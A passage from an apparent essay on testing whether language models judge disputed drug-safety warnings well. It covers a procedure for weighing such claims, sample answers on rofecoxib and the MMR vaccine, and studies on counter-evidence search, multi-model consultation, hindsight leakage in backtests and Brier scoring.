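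None of these experiments measured how often models dismiss warnings that officials have not yet accepted but that later prove true. The rate of that error is therefore unknown, even for the most tested models. A developer who relies on the existing tests will see scores improve as a model learns to reject more false claims, but won't see them fall if it also starts to reject true warnings.

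## How to build a calibrated answer and test it

A developer who wants a model to avoid both missed harms and false alarms needs a procedure the model can follow for any disputed claim, and a test that includes true and false warnings.

### A procedure for disputed claims

A model can work through a disputed medical claim in seven steps:

1. Identify the claim. Decide whether it says that a product does harm, that a standard treatment doesn't work, or that a rejected treatment does. Then pin down the dose, the patients and the outcome. Nobody can check "Vioxx is poison", but researchers can check whether 50 mg a day raises the risk of a heart attack.
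2. Choose a reference class. Use the narrowest group of similar claims whose outcomes somebody has counted, such as signals on the FDA's public list. If there is no such count, treat the starting probability as a guess.
3. Search for evidence on both sides. Run one search for evidence that the claim is true and another for evidence that it is false. Check the date of each document and whether anyone has retracted it.
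4. Estimate a probability. Adjust the starting odds for the features of this claim, giving most weight to any comparison between people who took the product and people who didn't.
5. Choose the response by its cost. Explaining a concern needs much less certainty than telling someone to stop a drug.
6. State what would change the judgment, such as the result of a trial in progress.
7. Tell anyone who suspects a reaction where to report it.

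The model should settle on the probability that a warning is true before it considers what to advise. Otherwise the risk of lowering vaccination rates, for example, could lead it to set that probability too low.

Where to report a suspected side effect depends on the country and the product. Americans report drug reactions to the FDA's MedWatch and vaccine reactions to a separate system, VAERS. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, covers both medicines and vaccines. All three accept reports from patients, who need only suspect that the product caused the symptom. The model can help by asking for the dose, the dates, and whether the symptom went away when the person stopped the drug. It shouldn't encourage reports from people who have only read about a side effect, because those reports would make the data worse.

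### Two model answers

Suppose an American with arthritis asks in December 2001 whether rofecoxib is bad for the heart. A good answer, using only what was public then, might be:

> Rofecoxib may well raise the risk of a heart attack, so I suggest calling your doctor this week, or today if you have heart disease. Chest pain needs emergency help. In a trial of about 8,000 people, 20 of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. The label does not mention this yet. The manufacturer says naproxen prevented heart attacks, but naproxen would have to work better than aspirin to explain the whole difference. The chance that rofecoxib itself does harm is roughly 70% at the trial's dose of 50 mg a day, and there is too little evidence to estimate it for lower doses. A large trial against placebo would settle the question. Rofecoxib also caused fewer serious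 stomach problems than naproxen. Your doctor can help you decide which risk matters more for you, and whether acetaminophen, or naproxen with a stomach-protecting drug, would work instead. If you have had a heart problem while taking rofecoxib, you or your doctor can report it to MedWatch.

Suppose a parent asks today whether the MMR vaccine causes autism:

> No. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones and found that autism was no more common in the vaccinated group. Many parents suspect a link because the first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get the vaccine. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, but it produced no new study that found one. The vaccine can cause a fever or a rash,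 and occasionally a seizure brought on by fever. Measles is far more dangerous. Even in rich countries it kills at least 1 in 1,000 of the children who catch it. If your child has had a worrying reaction, it's a good idea to talk to a doctor and report it to VAERS in the United States or Yellow Card in Britain. This answer would change if several large, careful studies found more autism in vaccinated children.

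The first answer gives a percentage to show the user how open the question was. The 70% is a judgment. Counts of label changes and petitions could supply a starting probability today, but they all came after 2001, so a model limited to what was known then could not have used them. Another careful reader might have said 60% or 80%, but the advice would have been the same, because even a small chance of heart attacks justifies a call to the doctor.

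The second answer is a plain "no" because the studies rule out any effect large enough to matter to a parent's decision. If the parent asks how sure the researchers are, the model should give the confidence interval from the largest study.

The rofecoxib answer discusses alternatives because other painkillers were available. A parent who refuses MMR has no comparable substitute, so the MMR answer describes measles instead. One good trial could have settled the rofecoxib question either way, but to change the MMR answer, a single study linking the vaccine to autism would have to outweigh several large ones that found no link.

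The first answer goes beyond the FDA's label, and the second contradicts the CDC's website. Both include information that the user's national authority leaves out of those sources.

### Searching for evidence against an answer

The third step matters because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3 8B, each of a set of US medical licensing questions eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those they were wrong. Asking a ninth time would have helped little, since every answer came from the same training.

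The researchers then had the model search for documents that supported a different answer, and asked the question eight more times with those documents included. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been right. The documents caused these changes. When the researchers told the model to challenge its answer but gave it no documents, none of the 746 answers changed, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

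When counter-evidence changes a model's answer, the new answer isn't necessarily correct. In one version of the test, which did not tell the model to play devil's advocate, counter-evidence changed about 12 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%), so a model that always switched would have done more harm than good. But the original answer was wrong in about a third of the cases where it changed, compared with 13% overall, so a change is a good reason to lower confidence and look further. An unchanged answer is a much weaker reason to raise confidence, because about 12% of the answers that didn't change were still wrong.

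Exam questions have one correct answer and come with mostly reliable reference documents. But a search for evidence against the safety of MMR will return many websites repeating Wakefield's claims, so the model has to judge the quality of what it finds. Some models are too easily swayed. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned up to 28.3% of its correct answers when Wang and colleagues showed it counter-evidence.

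### When models consult one another

Developers sometimes have several models, or several copies of one model, discuss a question before answering. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered independently. Each then read a short report on all three analyses and answered again.

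With Qwen3 32B on the English questions, the share of unanimous votes rose from 81% before discussion to 97% after, but the accuracy of unanimous answers fell from 90% to 85%. The final answers were not noticeably better than a simple majority vote taken before discussion.

The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well agreement revealed errors. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%. Across all the models and both languages, agreement scored 62% to 69% before the discussion and 54% to 57% after it.

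Agreement lost its value as a sign of correctness because dissenting copies switched to the majority's answer whether or not they were right. On questions that split the three copies two to one, the lone dissenter switched in 59% to 72% of cases when its answer was correct and the majority's was wrong, and in 63% to 78% when its own answer was wrong. In a simulation where only the wrong dissenters switched, agreement kept most of its value.

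Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes that copies of a model cast before any discussion to decide which answers a clinician should check. This suits drug warnings particularly well, because the only copy that gives weight to a new warning may be the one that identified the important trial. A developer should record that copy's reasons before discussion with the other copies can change its answer.

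### Designing a backtest

Testing for missed harms requires past warnings whose outcomes are now known, presented with only the evidence available before then. Each warning that proved true should be paired with one that proved false, about a similar kind of drug and an equally serious harm, with the same type of early evidence. Otherwise, a model could score well by learning that warnings about new drugs or serious harms tend to prove true.

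A matched set of 50 true and 50 false warnings can show whether a model ranks true warnings above false ones. But half of the warnings are true by design, so a model calibrated to the real rate of one in nine will look far too dismissive. To test calibration, researchers also need a complete set, such as every petition or signal from a given year, including the forgotten ones.

The best starting point is *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, which Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) built from the FDA's 2013 safety changes to drug labels. They began with 975 combinations of drug, event, date and label section. They removed events that earlier labels listed, events too vague to search for, and several other kinds, which left 91. After merging duplicates and near-synonyms, they had 62 true drug-event pairs, each with the month the label changed.

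The 75 negative pairs used for comparison are random recombinations of the same drugs and events, each checked to make sure the drug's label did not list the event. No drug or event could appear much more often in one group than in the other, so a program can't do well just by recognizing dangerous drugs or common side effects.

Harpaz and colleagues used the set to test the FDA's method of searching spontaneous reports. The method ranked a true pair above a negative one 81% of the time with reports up to late 2013, but only 70% of the time with reports up to the end of 2007. A language model tested at several dates should likewise do worse on the early ones, and one that does equally well at every date may have memorized the outcomes.

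The set has weaknesses for this purpose. Its negative pairs are random combinations that probably nobody ever warned about, so they are easier to reject than the false warnings about Bendectin or MMR. Some may also have proved true after 2013. The FDA may have begun investigating a true pair up to two years before the label changed, so experts can have become worried before the label date.

A new backtest could keep the method and add real warnings that failed. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as "true" and leave out disputed cases such as rosiglitazone and heart attacks. They should include claims that rejected cures work and claims that standard treatments fail, and score each kind separately. They should also test the same warning at several dates. For rofecoxib, the probability a good model assigns to the warning should rise between November 2000 and February 2001,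 when the FDA published the missing heart attacks.

### Hindsight

The training data of a current language model includes many accounts of rofecoxib's withdrawal. If the model gives the drug a 95% chance of causing heart attacks "as of 2001", nobody can tell whether that estimate comes from the trial evidence available then or from the later accounts.

Telling a model to forget later events doesn't stop it from using them. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about past economic figures and share prices. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers in which it reported already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For instance, it answered that it didn't know Intel's share price for January 2021, then picked the correct price from four close options as its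 prediction.

The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when forecasting later events. The models still kept 52% of their advantage on events that predated the end of their training. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others, although 98.8% of their explanations didn't mention later events.

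Some of that remaining advantage may be legitimate. Models know more about the background to events near the end of their training, so those events are easier to forecast even without knowing the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Neither a drop in scores after the training cut-off nor steady scores across it can therefore prove whether a model was remembering outcomes. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cut-off, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Both methods need many dated outcomes, and drug warnings provide few.

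Even a faint memory of the outcome can badly distort a score. Suppose a model using only evidence from 2001 gives rofecoxib a 70% chance of withdrawal. The squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If a vague memory of the withdrawal moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 85%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.0225. The distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and received heavy coverage afterwards, such as the famous drug withdrawals.

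The evidence given to the model can also leak the outcome. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, asked six models to predict which proteins drug developers would target for the first time in a trial for a given disease the following year. With evidence dated before the decision, the models did about as well as a simple count of past trials. With today's database, five of the six did clearly better, but mainly because the database usually contained the trial they were supposed to predict.

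A backtest on drug warnings can let in information from after the date being tested. The total number of reports about rofecoxib, for example, now includes reports filed after the drug was withdrawn. Restricting a web search by date is not enough, because today's search engine ranks old pages by what later became important. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, which returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Researchers should give the model a fixed set of documents, chosen by a rule they wrote before looking at the outcomes.

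### Comparing the remedies

Disguising the case is the easiest remedy, but models can often recognize it anyway. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, showed four models the designs of 675 cancer trials with the title, registration number and enrolment removed. The models returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 43% to 69% of the trials. A painkiller trial with 20 heart attacks in one group and 4 in the other would probably be even easier to recognize, and changing those numbers would change the evidence the model is supposed to weigh.

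Another remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that follow instructions. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve larger models with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. A model with a 2000 cut-off could in principle assess the rofecoxib trial without hindsight, but these models are far too weak. The 1999 models have about 124 million and 149 million parameters, and even DatedGPT's have only 1.3 billion. Models from these families scored close to chance when Qian and colleagues tested them on economic facts from before and after their cut-offs.

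Two other approaches keep a modern model and try to control what knowledge it uses. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to rely only on evidence from before a date set for each question. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks each claim in the model's reasoning and regenerates the answer if a claim depends on later knowledge. Either could reduce the use of later knowledge in the model's stated reasoning. But remembered outcomes can improve a forecast without appearing in the explanation, so an explanation that doesn't mention them would not show that the method had worked.

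The safest test is to ask about decisions that nobody has made yet. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) gives an example from September 2026, when the FDA was about to rule on a drug for FOP, a rare disease in which soft tissue turns to bone. The system put the chance of approval at about 58%, a rejection letter at 35% and an extension at 4%. It lowered its estimate of approval because the drug had missed the main goal of a randomized trial. Unlike a single forecast, hundreds of them could show whether the system is calibrated.

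Researchers could do the same with the FDA's quarterly list of potential signals, recording the model's probability on the day a signal appears and scoring it when the agency decides. Collecting even 30 signals that lead to no action would take about three years, plus the time the agency needs to decide, because the list produced about 50 signals a year from 2008 to 2019 and the FDA took no action on about a fifth of those it resolved. The test would also score the model against the regulator's decisions, which are not always correct, and it would miss warnings that regulators have not yet noticed. Petitions and published case reports could supply some of those warnings.

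The best test of calibration is to score forecasts made in advance, or at least forecasts of outcomes from after the model's training. Old cases such as rofecoxib are useful for checking how a model reasons, such as whether it notices that the trial had no placebo group. But a high score on them should count as only weak evidence of calibration, because the model may remember the outcomes. In Fezzi's study, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked a completed trial above an abandoned one 90% of the time on the old trials, but only 72% of the time on trials settled after November 2025. The newer trials may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

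### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. For example, suppose three models rate the same 100 hypothetical claims, of which 11 are true. The first gives every claim a 2% chance of being true, and the second gives every claim 11%. The third separates the claims into two groups, giving 45% to 20 claims, of which 9 are true, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 are true.

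For the first model, the score is (11 × 0.98² + 89 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.106. The table gives all three scores. Its last column is calculated on the assumption that a model suggests calling the prescriber whenever the probability is above 5%, and that 5 days of good health are lost for each needless call and 95 for each missed harm.

| Model | Brier score | Calls suggested | True warnings missed | Days of health lost |
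|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every claim | 0.106 | 0 | 11 | 1,045 |
| 11% for every claim | 0.098 | 100 | 0 | 445 |
| 45% for 20 claims, 2.5% for 80 | 0.069 | 20 | 2 | 245 |

On a yes-or-no test, the first model would get 89 of the 100 claims right but miss every real danger. The second is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one warning from another. The third is equally well calibrated and much more useful.

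The first two models have nearly the same Brier score, although patients lose more than twice as many days with the first. The score penalizes errors in either direction equally, but a missed harm usually hurts a patient more than a false alarm does. A developer should therefore report the Brier score, the number of missed harms and false alarms, and the days patients lose under stated assumptions.

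A Brier score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked trials much better than chance, but it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from predicting the base rate for every trial. Rescaling its answers to be less extreme improved the score to 0.148.

### Harm that leaves no record

Even a good backtest scores only what a model writes. The harm depends on what people do after reading it, which hardly anyone can find out. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that AI health advice can injure people without leaving any record outside the company that runs the model.

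"A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what it had told him. Reports about a harmful drug, by contrast, can accumulate until someone sees a pattern.

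Missed harms are especially hard to trace, because a user whom a model wrongly reassured may never connect a later illness with that answer.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own conversations so they can show them to a doctor. They also want a system that collects and investigates reports of harmful answers, and access for independent researchers. These proposals are sensible, but health conversations are sensitive, and any shared data would need strong protection. Like spontaneous reports, a count of complaints also would not show how many similar answers did no harm.

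They also make a riskier recommendation, that platforms answer health questions only from sources vetted by professional medical societies. That would block a lot of bad advice, perhaps including the advice about bromide. But a model with this restriction in 2001 might have had nothing to tell a patient about rofecoxib and heart attacks, because the best evidence was in an FDA review that no society had yet turned into advice.
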